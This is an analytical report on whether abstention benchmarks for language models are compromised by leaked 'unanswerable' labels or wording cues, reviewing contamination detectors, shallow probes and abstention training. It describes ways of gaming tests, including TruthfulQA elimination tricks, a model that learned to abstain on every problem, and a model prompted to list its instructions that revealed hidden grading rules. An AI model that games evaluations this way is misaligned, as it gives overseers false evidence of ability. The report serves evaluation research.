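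This is only partial evidence, because Bang and colleagues looked at the questions the model got wrong, and the model may have memorized the answers to many of the others. They also mention reference answers such as "I have no comment", which are effectively unanswerability labels. Scores on those questions alone would be more relevant to abstention than the overall score, but the analysis doesn't separate them.

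### BIG-bench and the Known Unknowns questions

BIG-bench is a large collaborative collection of tests for language models. Its files contain a *canary string*, a unique code that developers can search for to remove the files from their training data. This works only if developers run the search and every copy of the questions keeps the code. Someone who pastes a few questions into a blog post will probably leave it out. A model that can recite the code was trained on text containing it, but that text could be a discussion of canary strings rather than a test file.

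OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the reported results. OpenAI didn't say which parts, and the disclosure doesn't cover the models in AbstentionBench, which are newer and come from several companies. It is not known whether any of those models trained on the Known Unknowns questions, with or without labels.

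Known Unknowns mixes questions that have known answers with others, such as questions about future events or unsolved problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found near-perfect abstention on it in 2025, but the test has only 46 items, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026). About half of the items are probably unanswerable, because the three commercial models' scores in the first section of this report (82.6%, 95.7% and 100%) match 19, 22 and 23 correct abstentions out of 23. A model that abstains on 88% of unanswerable questions would still have about a 5% chance of abstaining on all 23.

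If models can recognize nine in ten of these questions as unanswerable without leaked labels, the leak could have added only two or three abstentions. The questions do look easy, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that models generally handled questions with unknown answers well but struggled with every other type. A leak of BIG-bench would not explain the models' success on the other questions of this type, which come from KUQ and CoCoNot.

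Those two datasets are also public, and each could have leaked separately. But public labels evidently don't guarantee a high abstention rate. SQuAD 2.0's labels have been public since 2018, yet models trained directly on that kind of question still miss more than a quarter. A simpler explanation is that a model can often recognize an unsolved problem or a future event from the question and its general knowledge, whereas SQuAD 2.0 requires it to check a paragraph closely. Legitimate knowledge and easy questions probably explain most of the Known Unknowns score. The wording may also help, since a question about the future usually mentions a future date.

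More recent results don't point to a growing leak either. Gemini 3 scored 82.6%, below the near-perfect level of 2025, even though the questions had more opportunity to enter a newer model's training data. But the test has only 23 items, so the difference is about four questions, and the testers may have judged the responses differently.

### Does abstention training teach a skill or a habit?

Training a model on abstention data can raise its score in a way that doesn't carry over to other questions, even if no test items leak. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) trained T5, a small language model, to reply "unanswerable" by pairing questions with randomly chosen text. On text that discussed the question's subject but didn't give the answer, the model's abstention rate fell as low as 1.1%. The model had apparently learned to detect a mismatch in subject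 between the question and the text, which was all its training examples required.

Adding unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, in which the paragraph is always on the right topic, raised the rate on unanswerable items to between 98.3% and 100% for every kind of text tested. The model therefore learned something from the new examples that worked outside SQuAD 2.0. It is less certain how selective the model became, because these rates don't include answerable items.

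The open Tülu models show a similar unevenness on a larger scale. Their developers trained them in stages, with CoCoNot's abstention examples among the data, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested the models after each stage. The 8-billion-parameter version's average abstention rate was 44% before this training, 43% after the first stage and 51% at the end. The 70-billion-parameter version's rates at the same points were 49%, 57% and 66%. The gains covered most reasons for abstaining, but the rate on questions with missing context dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such examples. Because the training changed many things at once, the gains can't be attributed to CoCoNot alone.

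Arora and colleagues went further and used no abstention labels at all. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with known answers and allowed it to reply "I don't know" to any of them. The obvious way to do this is to reward a correct answer with 1, a wrong answer with 0 and an abstention with some amount *c* in between. They found that this can fail badly. With *c* at 0.4, a smaller model learned to abstain on every problem. Once a model almost always abstains, it attempts so few problems that training provides very little signal to change its behaviour. Their method instead maximizes, for each problem,

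(1 − *c*) log *P*(correct) + *c* log *P*(not wrong)

where "not wrong" includes both correct answers and abstentions. The first term falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing a model that always abstains back towards solving problems. With this method and the same *c*, the smaller model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

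Each prompt ends with a sentence telling the model how cautious to be, and training uses a matching value of *c*. The sentences range from an instruction always to attempt an answer (*c* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*c* = 0.8). On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, moving from the least cautious setting to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only about 3 points, which shows that the model had learned something about which problems it could solve.

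It is harder to say whether this carries over to unanswerable questions. Arora and colleagues tested the model on 8,220 items from AbstentionBench, of which 3,678 were unanswerable. Its average F1 score, which combines the abstention rate with precision, rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 0.590. They take this as a hint of generalization beyond mathematics.

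The hint is weaker than the numbers suggest. A model that abstained on all 8,220 items would have an abstention rate of 1 and a precision of 3,678 / 8,220, or 0.447. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.447 × 1 / (0.447 + 1) ≈ 0.62

This score is higher than the chat model's and not far below the trained model's best. Averaging over the separate datasets would change the figure somewhat, but one would expect F1 to rise with caution even if the extra abstentions fell on items more or less at random. Reporting the abstention rate and precision separately for each setting would show how selective the model was.

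The comparison with the chat model has other problems. The trained model's prompt offered "I don't know" as a response and urged caution, and Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that instructions alone can raise abstention. The scoring also differed. The trained model's response counted as an abstention only if it matched "I don't know" exactly, while a second model judged the chat model's responses.

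Arora and colleagues point out that AbstentionBench penalizes their model for doing what it learned to do, which is to abstain on questions that are too hard for it. When it abstains on a graduate-level science question for this reason, the benchmark counts the abstention as unnecessary. Recognizing that a problem is beyond one's ability is a different skill from recognizing that it has no answer, and a single F1 score combines the two.

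The mathematics training in this experiment contained no unanswerability labels, so any abstention the model learned from it cannot have come from AbstentionBench's source datasets. However, Qwen's original pretraining may have included labels from any of those public datasets, and a prompt that encourages caution could make the model more likely to act on labels it had already memorized.

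## Can contamination detectors find a leaked "unanswerable" label?

Contamination detectors test whether a model trained on a particular benchmark, either by searching the training data or by looking for signs of familiarity in the model's behaviour. They can often show that a model has seen a dataset's text. No published detector seems to target unanswerability labels, so the results below concern ordinary text and answers, and any conclusion about abstention is inferred from them.

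### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to look for the test items in the training data. GPT-3's developers flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with that data, which included over 90% of SQuAD 2.0 (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023, *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*). These flags are little evidence that the labels leaked, because SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, which GPT-3 trained on, and a match with the paragraph is enough to flag an item even if the question never leaked.

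Most developers don't release their training data, so Li, Guerin and Lin searched the web for each question with its correct answer filled in, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the training text for many models. They allowed small differences in wording and recorded whether each page contained the answer as well as the question.

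Across six multiple-choice tests, the contaminated share ranged from 1.1% to 45.8%. In MMLU it was 29.1%, made up of 678 questions that appeared alone and 3,399 that appeared with their answers. Over all six tests, 87% of the contaminated items appeared with their answers, so when a question from an ordinary test leaks, its label usually leaks too.

Leaked answers also seem to affect scores more than leaked questions alone. Llama 2 70B got 68.8% on clean MMLU questions, 71.6% on questions that had leaked with answers and 56.7% on questions that had leaked without them. The groups may differ in difficulty, so the last figure doesn't show that seeing a question lowers scores. The effect varied by test. One model scored 14 points higher on leaked items in C-Eval, a Chinese exam, but most models gained little on MMLU.

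This method comes closest to checking the label directly, because a person can read the page and see whether the label is there. It is hard to automate for abstention because the search looks for an answer, and an unanswerable item has none. A blog post might quote the whaling-treaty question and remark that the paragraph never names the treaty, which reveals the label in words that can't be specified in advance. The search engine's limit on query length also rules out tests with long passages. For a few hundred items, a person could search for the questions alone and read the matching pages.

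### Token probabilities

Without the training data, an auditor can check whether the model finds the test unusually predictable. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, measured this as

−(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *q*(*d*<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *q* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A low value could mean that the model has seen the text or that the text is easy. For SQuAD 2.0, Li therefore used two comparisons, Wikipedia text from the model's training period and newer Wikipedia articles.

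Li's method tests a dataset as a whole, and by this measure GPT-3 and three LLaMA models had all memorized SQuAD 2.0 to some extent. But Li scored only the paragraphs, because there were no new questions and answers to compare with. The paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so any model trained on Wikipedia would probably give a similar result.

Min-K% Prob also uses token probabilities, but it averages only the probabilities of the least likely *k*% of tokens in a text, as Braun explains. Unfamiliar text should contain more tokens that the model rates as unlikely. Researchers usually report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen leaked text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. In a comparison in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), Min-K% had an AUC of 78.5% at distinguishing whole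 datasets that models had trained on from ones they hadn't. It can also score single items, but the signal is much weaker.

A short label barely affects either statistic. Suppose a SQuAD 2.0 item is 150 tokens long, including a one-token label. If memorization raised the label's probability from 50% to 100%, Li's measure would fall by 1/150, or less than 0.01. Min-K% with *k* at 5 would average the seven or eight least likely tokens. A token with a 50% probability would rarely be among them, so memorizing the label would usually leave the score unchanged.

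### Order and exact wording

Oren and colleagues proposed in 2023 to test for contamination by comparing how well a model predicts a dataset file in its published order and in random orders. The published order is often arbitrary, and when it is, a model that has never seen the file should predict it no better than the random ones. The test needs token probabilities and assesses the dataset as a whole.

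Models can remember the order of a benchmark's questions very well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a test that gave models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. In one case, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more questions from OpenBookQA, a science test, in file order. It reproduced 14 of them exactly, with their options and answers.

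The same experiment shows that a model can reproduce a question without its label. On HellaSwag, the four models reproduced between 2.0% and 3.4% of the questions, but none with the full set of options and the correct answer. HellaSwag draws on public how-to articles, so a model could have learned the question text from those articles without seeing the test.

The Data Contamination Quiz works on closed models, because it needs only their answers. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, show the model an original test item, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and a "none of these" option. The model has to pick the original. Since models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the researchers first run a quiz that leaves out the originals. They then put the originals in positions the model rarely chose, and correct for chance with

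κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of originals the model picks and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often it chose that position when no original was there. With invented figures of 60% and 10%, κ is 0.56, and the quiz would estimate that the model had memorized between 56% and 60% of the items.

This correction deals only with position. A model might also prefer the original because it reads more naturally than text full of substituted synonyms, and a quiz on a dataset newer than the model would show how often that happens. The quiz can't show whether a model has memorized the labels, because Golchin and Surdeanu attach the same label to every version of an item, so a model could get a perfect score by remembering only the wording.

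### A simulated leak

To compare detectors fairly, one needs to know which items leaked. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, chose 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly and found harder than average to predict. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten rounds, held back the other 300, and asked three detectors to tell them apart:

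- **Truncated question.** The model sees only the last seven words of the question, plus the options. If it still picks the correct answer, the detector flags the item.
- **Option order.** The detector flags the item if the model gives the published order of the options a higher probability than any other order. With four options there are 24 orders to check.
- **Option completion.** The model writes out the options itself, and the detector flags the item if it reproduces at least one of the four.

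Truncation needs only the model's answers, option completion needs only its generated text, and option order needs token probabilities. All three check items individually. The table gives their F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of leaked items caught with the share of flags that were correct.

| Test and model | Truncated question | Option order | Option completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen 0.5B | 55.7 | 82.8 | 88.2 |
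| MMLU, Qwen 7B | 56.9 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| MMLU, Gemma 7B | 68.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| MMLU, LLaMA 8B | 50.5 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen 0.5B | 60.9 | 81.1 | 99.8 |
| HellaSwag, Qwen 7B | 67.9 | 77.7 | 96.0 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 7B | 71.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| HellaSwag, LLaMA 8B | 68.7 | 85.4 | 100.0 |

A detector that flagged all 600 items would have caught every leak, and half its flags would have been correct, for an F1 of 66.7. The truncated-question test did worse than that in four of the eight settings and only slightly better in the rest. The other two detectors clearly worked, but conditions were favourable. Ten rounds of training is a heavy leak, the model had found the questions unfamiliar, and the researchers tuned the threshold for option completion on the same simulated leaks.

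The two better detectors rely on memory of the answer options, and most abstention items have no options. The truncated-question test does check the answer, but it doesn't work for abstention because truncation can remove the information that makes a question answerable. For example, the prednisone question and a version that states the dog's weight earlier would both be reduced to "how much should I give my dog?" A good model should abstain on both truncated questions, whether or not it has seen the originals.

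### CoDeC and its critics

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, is the method that Zawalski and colleagues propose. It measures how well a model predicts each item *x* alone, and again after reading another item from the same dataset:

Δ(*x*) = log *p*(*x* after another item) − log *p*(*x* alone)

The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. An extra example normally helps, because it shows the model the dataset's style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset already knows these, and the example may disrupt its memory of the exact words. The researchers treat a score above 80% as a warning and one below 60% as no evidence of contamination. The method needs token probabilities. About a hundred items are enough for a stable score.

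CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, then tested CoDeC on a harder task. Using text from four sources in the Pile, a public training corpus, they checked whether it could distinguish text that Pythia models had trained on from text held back for testing. CoDeC marked everything as contaminated at all four model sizes, so it was right in 16 of 32 cases.

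LLM dataset inference, which combines many weak signals and compares the suspect data with similar data the model hasn't seen, was right in 28 cases. A version that generates its own comparison data was right in 12. Across all the experiments, which covered 25 models, the three methods gave the right verdict in 201 of 335 cases.

The two papers disagree less than these numbers suggest. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data, since similar data can also produce one. When they trained a model on some MMLU questions, the score also rose on MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. They consider this a strength because it catches developers who train on close imitations of a test.

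CoDeC has a serious limitation for abstention tests. Anyone may train on SQuAD 2.0's public training questions, and CoDeC would then probably flag the test questions too, whether or not they had leaked. Zawalski and colleagues also recommend scoring only text that the model would certainly have seen, such as the question without its answer, because unfamiliar formatting distorts the result. Following that advice would exclude the "unanswerable" label from the contamination check.

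### Detectors tested on mismatched data

The gap between 99.9% and 16 out of 32 reflects a wider problem, which is that a detector can separate leaked texts from clean ones without detecting whether the model memorized them, if the two sets differ in topic, date or style. Braun concludes that much of the reported success at identifying training data comes from how researchers built the two sets. When they split the sets by date, even a classifier that never uses the model can do well.

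*FiMMIA* (2025) used simple classifiers of this kind to check recent datasets for testing detectors, and found severe mismatches in most of them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) includes two versions of its test to measure the problem. One matches the leaked and clean texts on quality, date and vocabulary, and the other matches them only on number and length.

CoDeC's 99.9% is open to this objection, because the training datasets were mostly general sources such as Wikipedia and code, while many of the unseen datasets were benchmarks. But mismatch can't explain everything, because when Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on chosen datasets, the scores for those datasets rose above 90% even though the text hadn't changed.

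### Paraphrased leaks and reinforcement learning

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, planted SQuAD items in the training data of a small model, Pythia-160M, in four forms: the original question and answer, a paraphrase, a version with the words shuffled, and the answer without the question. They included each of 200 items four times and left out another 200. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same background text without any of the items, and they repeated the experiment five times.

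The original wording left the strongest trace, followed by the paraphrases and then the shuffled text. The answers alone left no detectable trace, since their apparent effect came from drift in the baseline. The answers-only test is the closest published experiment to a leak of labels without questions, but it used a very small model and few repetitions, so a larger model might still memorize the labels.

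Later training can also hide a leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions to half the questions from six difficult tests, mostly in mathematics. This raised its average score by 8.8 points compared with training on clean data. Three simple detectors, including Min-K%, then had an average AUC of 73%. After a short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, their average AUC fell to 58%, although the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning.

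They trace most of this to clipping, a common rule that limits how far a single training step can change the model. Without clipping, the AUC of a basic detector fell by about 2 points instead of 14.

Leaks in the last stage of training were hard to detect even when no further training hid them. When Wang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models on test questions with worked solutions, one model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, but nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, so there was hardly any difference between seen and unseen questions for the detectors to find.

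*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer for questions that leak during reinforcement learning. Its detector, Self-Critique, asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it in a different way. It compares how uncertain the model was at each token in the two responses. If the patterns are very similar, the model probably couldn't depart from a solution it had learned. Older detectors performed close to chance on such leaks, and Self-Critique improved on their AUC by up to 30%.

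It is less clear how much these leaks matter, since Wang and colleagues found that adding the test questions to a short round of reinforcement learning didn't significantly change scores. Self-Critique is also poorly suited to abstention benchmarks. A model that correctly identifies a question as unanswerable should abstain again when asked for another solution, so it would look like a contaminated one.

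### Why a yes-or-no label is hard to match

The table shows what each method can detect.

| Method | Access needed | Verdict on | Detects question text? | Detects an unanswerability label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Training data or a web index | Item | Yes | Only if someone reads the matching text |
| Perplexity against baselines | Token probabilities | Dataset | Yes, but only paragraphs in SQuAD 2.0 | No |
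| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities | Item or dataset | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Published order | Token probabilities | Dataset | Yes | Not separately from the text |
| Data Contamination Quiz | Model's answers | Dataset | Yes | No |
| Truncated question | Model's answers | Item | Weakly | No, since the cut makes most questions unanswerable |
| Option order | Token probabilities | Item | Options only | No |
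| Option completion | Generated text | Item | Options only | No |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | Dataset | Yes, along with similar text | No |
| Writing on past the answer | Generated text | Item | Yes | A match would be weak evidence |

The results in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* help explain the last row. The paper counts an item as leaked only if the model reproduces both the question and the answer, but a short answer adds little evidence of a leak. All four models appeared to have memorized between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including two that showed almost no leakage from other benchmarks. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the question is who gets the easier cases in one version and the harder cases in the other. A model that sees one sentence can write the other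 and switch the answer, so the researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

Many abstention tests also consist of such pairs, and the "unanswerable" label is even easier to produce than a WinoGrande answer because it is the same for every unanswerable item.

Parts of an answer key that are hard to guess give much better evidence of a leak than a yes-or-no label does. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on computer tasks with hidden grading rules. The researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, and on 34 of 66 tasks the list seemed to include a hidden rule, compared with 6 tasks for the previous model. On a task to harmonize a melody, for instance, it gave the exact ranges that the grader required for all four voices, which a model is very unlikely to guess.

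### What a test for labels would need

A test for leaked labels would have to measure the label separately from the question. An auditor could show the model each item in the format in which the dataset stores it, up to the point where the label comes, and compute

*s* = log *p*(correct label) − log *p*(opposite label)

in the dataset's own wording, such as "yes" or "no" after "should abstain". A model that judges questions well would have a high *s* on every item, seen or unseen. The evidence for memory would be a higher average on items that were exposed in training than on matched items that weren't.

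The items should include answerable ones, to distinguish a leak from caution. A cautious model would favour "yes" on every item, which raises *s* on unanswerable items and lowers it on answerable ones. A leak of the full file should raise *s* on both.

The result of Shihab and colleagues on leaked answers shows why a model known to be clean is needed as well. Suppose the suspect model gives the correct label a probability of 85% on exposed items and 75% on unexposed ones. If a clean model gives 79% and 75% on the same two groups, the exposed items are slightly easier, and only 6 of the 10 points could come from the leak. (These figures are invented.)

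An auditor could also ask for the label without showing the model the question. SQuAD stores each question with an identification code, so the auditor could provide only the code. The model couldn't judge whether the question is answerable, so correct labels would suggest that it remembers the file. The auditor would still need to test items the model hasn't seen, because codes assigned in batches might reveal the label. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would miss a model that remembers questions and labels but not codes.

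An auditor can test for a label's wording only if they know that wording, and a blog post or paper that leaked the label would phrase it differently than the benchmark does. If developers used test items in reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know", the model would never have read a label. The auditor could then only compare how often it abstains on exposed and unexposed items.

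Shihab and colleagues provide a formula for how many items such a comparison requires. To detect a leak 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

*m* = (2.486 / (α*e*))²

items, where α is the share of them that leaked. The quantity *e* is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation for clean items. If a model abstains on 90% of leaked unanswerable items and 70% of clean ones, *e* is 0.20 / √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.44. The auditor would need about 33 items if all the labels had leaked, 130 if half had, and 3,250 if one in ten had. These numbers assume that the abstention rate on clean items is already known precisely. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equal number of clean items, each group must be twice as large.

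The formula gives only a rough scale, since its predictions failed in all nine settings where Shihab and colleagues checked them directly. It still suggests that BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, with about 23 unanswerable items, is too small for this test even if every label leaked. AbstentionBench caps each source at 3,500 items, including answerable ones, so an auditor who compared abstention rates on a single source would probably miss a leak of one label in ten.

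## How much of an abstention score can wording cues explain?

Suppose the builders of an abstention test invent institutions for their unanswerable questions and take the answerable ones from an old trivia quiz. The word "observatory" might then appear mostly in unanswerable questions, and a program that counts words could predict many of the labels without understanding anything. Researchers use programs like this, known as *shallow probes*, to measure surface cues. A typical probe turns each question into numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, such as its length or how often it uses a certain word, and estimates the probability that its label is "unanswerable" as

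1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …)</sup>)

The probe learns the weights *w* from one set of labelled questions and predicts the labels of another set. Some probes are also *question-blind*, which means they receive only the answer options.

If a probe beats always guessing the most common label, its input text contains information about the label, but this doesn't mean that any particular language model uses that information. The probe learned from labelled test items that "observatory" goes with "unanswerable". A model that wasn't trained on the test, or anything like it, has no basis for making that connection.

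### Questions without their passages

In a reading test, whether a question has an answer depends on the accompanying text, so the label should ideally be unpredictable from the question alone. Asai and Choi (2020) checked this in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* by training BERT to predict unanswerability labels from only the questions. Besides SQuAD 2.0, they used Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia articles, and TyDi QA, a similar test with questions by native speakers of 11 languages. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

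| Test | Always guessing the most common label | Question only | Full system, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

The question-only model's gain over the baseline is about the same on all three tests (13.0, 13.8 and 12.0 points). Its score is lower on SQuAD 2.0, but so is the baseline. Asai and Choi were surprised by that low score and suggest that the crowdworkers had succeeded in making unanswerable questions look like answerable ones. The paragraph adds more on SQuAD 2.0 than on the other two tests. The question-only gain equals 29% of the full system's gain there, compared with 58% on Natural Questions and 57% on TyDi QA.

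These percentages suggest how much of a score wording cues could explain, but a full system might get the same questions right by reading the text. One hint that the Natural Questions system did rely on the question is that its answerability predictor was only about as accurate as the question-only model. A later step that adjusts the system's thresholds helped it catch up.

Some wording cues are also good reasons to abstain. Asai and Choi looked at 50 Natural Questions items that both models had classified correctly. About a third were too vague or weren't really questions, such as a song title followed by the singer's name. Roughly one in eight contained a phrase like "which of the following" with no options after it. A careful reader would abstain on both kinds without seeing the article. Another one in seven asked for a list or a "top 10", which annotators often mark as unanswerable because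 no single paragraph contains the whole answer. Asking for a list is closer to a true surface cue, because the label reflects the dataset's rules and a model could often answer such a question from several paragraphs.

### The cue depends on how the test was made

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) ran the same kind of probe on two tests with very different origins. The probe counts the words in a question and ignores their order. Its AUROC, another name for the AUC used for contamination detectors, measures how well it ranks unanswerable questions above answerable ones. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

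On SelfAware, whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, the AUROC was 0.87. On CREPE, where all the questions come from one Reddit forum and about a quarter rest on a false premise, it was 0.59. The reasons to abstain also differ between the two tests, and a false premise may be harder to detect from single words than, say, a philosophical question. Still, taking both kinds of question from one source probably removes much of the wording cue.

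AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, so one figure for the whole benchmark would hide a lot of variation. Length is probably an especially strong cue in its three deletion-based datasets, because each unanswerable copy is shorter than its answerable original. Word count alone might separate the two versions well. A model that relied on length would do well on those datasets but wrongly abstain on short problems that are complete.

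### Know2Guess

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, give the most detailed account of cues in an abstention test, and they measure cues and model behaviour on the same items. Their test has 1,200 questions, of which 960 have answers. These come from five public datasets covering trivia, science, medicine, common sense and multi-step reasoning, and in 240 of them the researchers added a complication such as a misleading hint. A program generated the other 240 questions, the synthetic unknowns, from templates:

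- 96 ask about invented things, for example who made the mural "Northern Survey" in the Alderport civic hall.
- 84 combine plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, for example who won the "Valewick Medal" for a particular radio series.
- 60 leave out a necessary fact, for example by asking for a publication's lead editor after saying that the catalogue names two editors and doesn't identify the lead.

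Reviewers checked every unknown, and searches of public indexes turned up no answers.

Meng and colleagues trained the probe on 120 development questions, including 27 unknowns, and tested it on the other 1,080, including 213 unknowns. Its features were counts of short runs of letters, single words and two-word phrases. No family of templates appeared in both sets, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a sentence pattern from training. Its AUROC was still 0.98. Words such as "observatory", "composer", "festival" and "was" predicted an unknown, while "is" and "what" predicted an answerable question.

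At its default threshold of 50% predicted probability, the probe caught only 46% of the unknowns (97 of 213). This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.98 because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every unknown scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and every answerable question scored below 0.3, the ranking would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss about half the unknowns. The probe flagged none of the 867 answerable questions, so there was room to lower the threshold.

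We can estimate the effect of a lower threshold by assuming that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. This assumption predicts about one false alarm at the default threshold, which fits the known result. The last row below uses the threshold at which the probe flags as many answerable questions as Qwen3.5-9B abstains on.

| | Abstention rate on unknowns | Unnecessary abstention |
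|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.3% | 0.1% |
| Probe, default threshold | 45.5% | 0% |
| Probe, lower threshold (estimate) | about 92% | 5.7% |

So a probe that only counts words and letters could match the abstention of Qwen3.5-9B, which had the best overall score of the nine models tested. Mistral does somewhat better than the probe would, since the same estimate gives the probe about 88% at Mistral's 3.6% rate of unnecessary abstention. In principle, wording cues could explain nearly all of these abstention scores.

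Wording cues may not explain much of an abstention score. Under the standard instructions, they had little effect on Llama-3-8B, which missed 89% of the unknowns although the same cues were available to it. When Meng and colleagues gave it a more compact version of the instructions and left the questions unchanged, its abstention rate rose to 73%, and its unnecessary abstention rose to only 6%.

Qwen3-8B abstained on all the unknowns, but this is much less impressive given that it also abstained on 312 answerable questions. The probe had flagged none of those 312, so general caution or missing knowledge explains these abstentions better than the cues do. Either could also explain many of its abstentions on the unknowns.

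Label memorization can't explain the high scores either, because the models were released before the benchmark. The scores are direct evidence that a model can abstain on more than 90% of unanswerable items without having seen their labels. The models could still have learned a related cue elsewhere, for instance from abstention training data full of invented names. A tester could check this by writing answerable questions in the same style, about real observatories, composers and festivals, and measuring whether unnecessary abstention rises.

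Meng and colleagues also looked for contamination, but their comparisons are too small and unstable to be conclusive. Without access to the models' training data, they guessed at exposure by marking each answerable question as low, medium or high risk, based on features such as how well known its subject is. Matching high-risk with low-risk questions of the same domain, type and difficulty zone left only ten in each group, so a single question changed the result by 10 points. Qwen3.5-9B was 10 points more accurate on the high-risk questions, Mistral was 10 points less accurate, and Qwen3-8B showed no difference.

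Looser matching gave larger groups but contradictory results. When questions were matched only by domain, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral were each about 9 points more accurate on the high-risk ones. When questions were matched only by zone, the difference was −10 points for Qwen3.5-9B and +42 for Mistral. Meng and colleagues attribute these swings to differences in the mix of questions. They also left the unknowns out of all these comparisons, so the results provide no evidence about leaked unanswerability labels.

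### Passing a truthfulness test without the questions

Probes of TruthfulQA address a related problem, because they separate true answers from false ones rather than answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The original multiple-choice version has one correct option per question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on this version with the question hidden.

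The tree relies on two tricks. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another, because that option can't be the only correct answer. For example, a song about smoking weed is also about smoking marijuana, and vice versa, so both options must be wrong. The second is to pick the odd one out, such as the one option about childhood innocence among several about drugs. The tree uses whichever trick leaves fewer options and guesses among those.

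The 79.6% depends on applying the tricks without error, and TurnTrout notes that it may be a slight overestimate because of a logical flaw that Alex Cloud pointed out. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks, still without seeing the questions, the tree scored 66.6%. Random guessing would score 22.4%.

TruthfulQA responded with a new version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer, which rules out both tricks. TruthfulQA also argued that models had probably not used the tricks much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. This is some evidence, but guessing alone gets 50% on the new version, so a model that had gained a few points from the tricks could still have scored higher without them.

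Two options can still differ in style. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on the answer pairs from half of the new version, without the questions. On the other half, it picked the correct answer 83% of the time. This result doesn't show which cues the model used, and some of the accuracy may come from knowledge, since a statement about watermelons growing in the stomach looks false whatever the question.

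In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a probe whose only inputs were six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. The probe classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, and the word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

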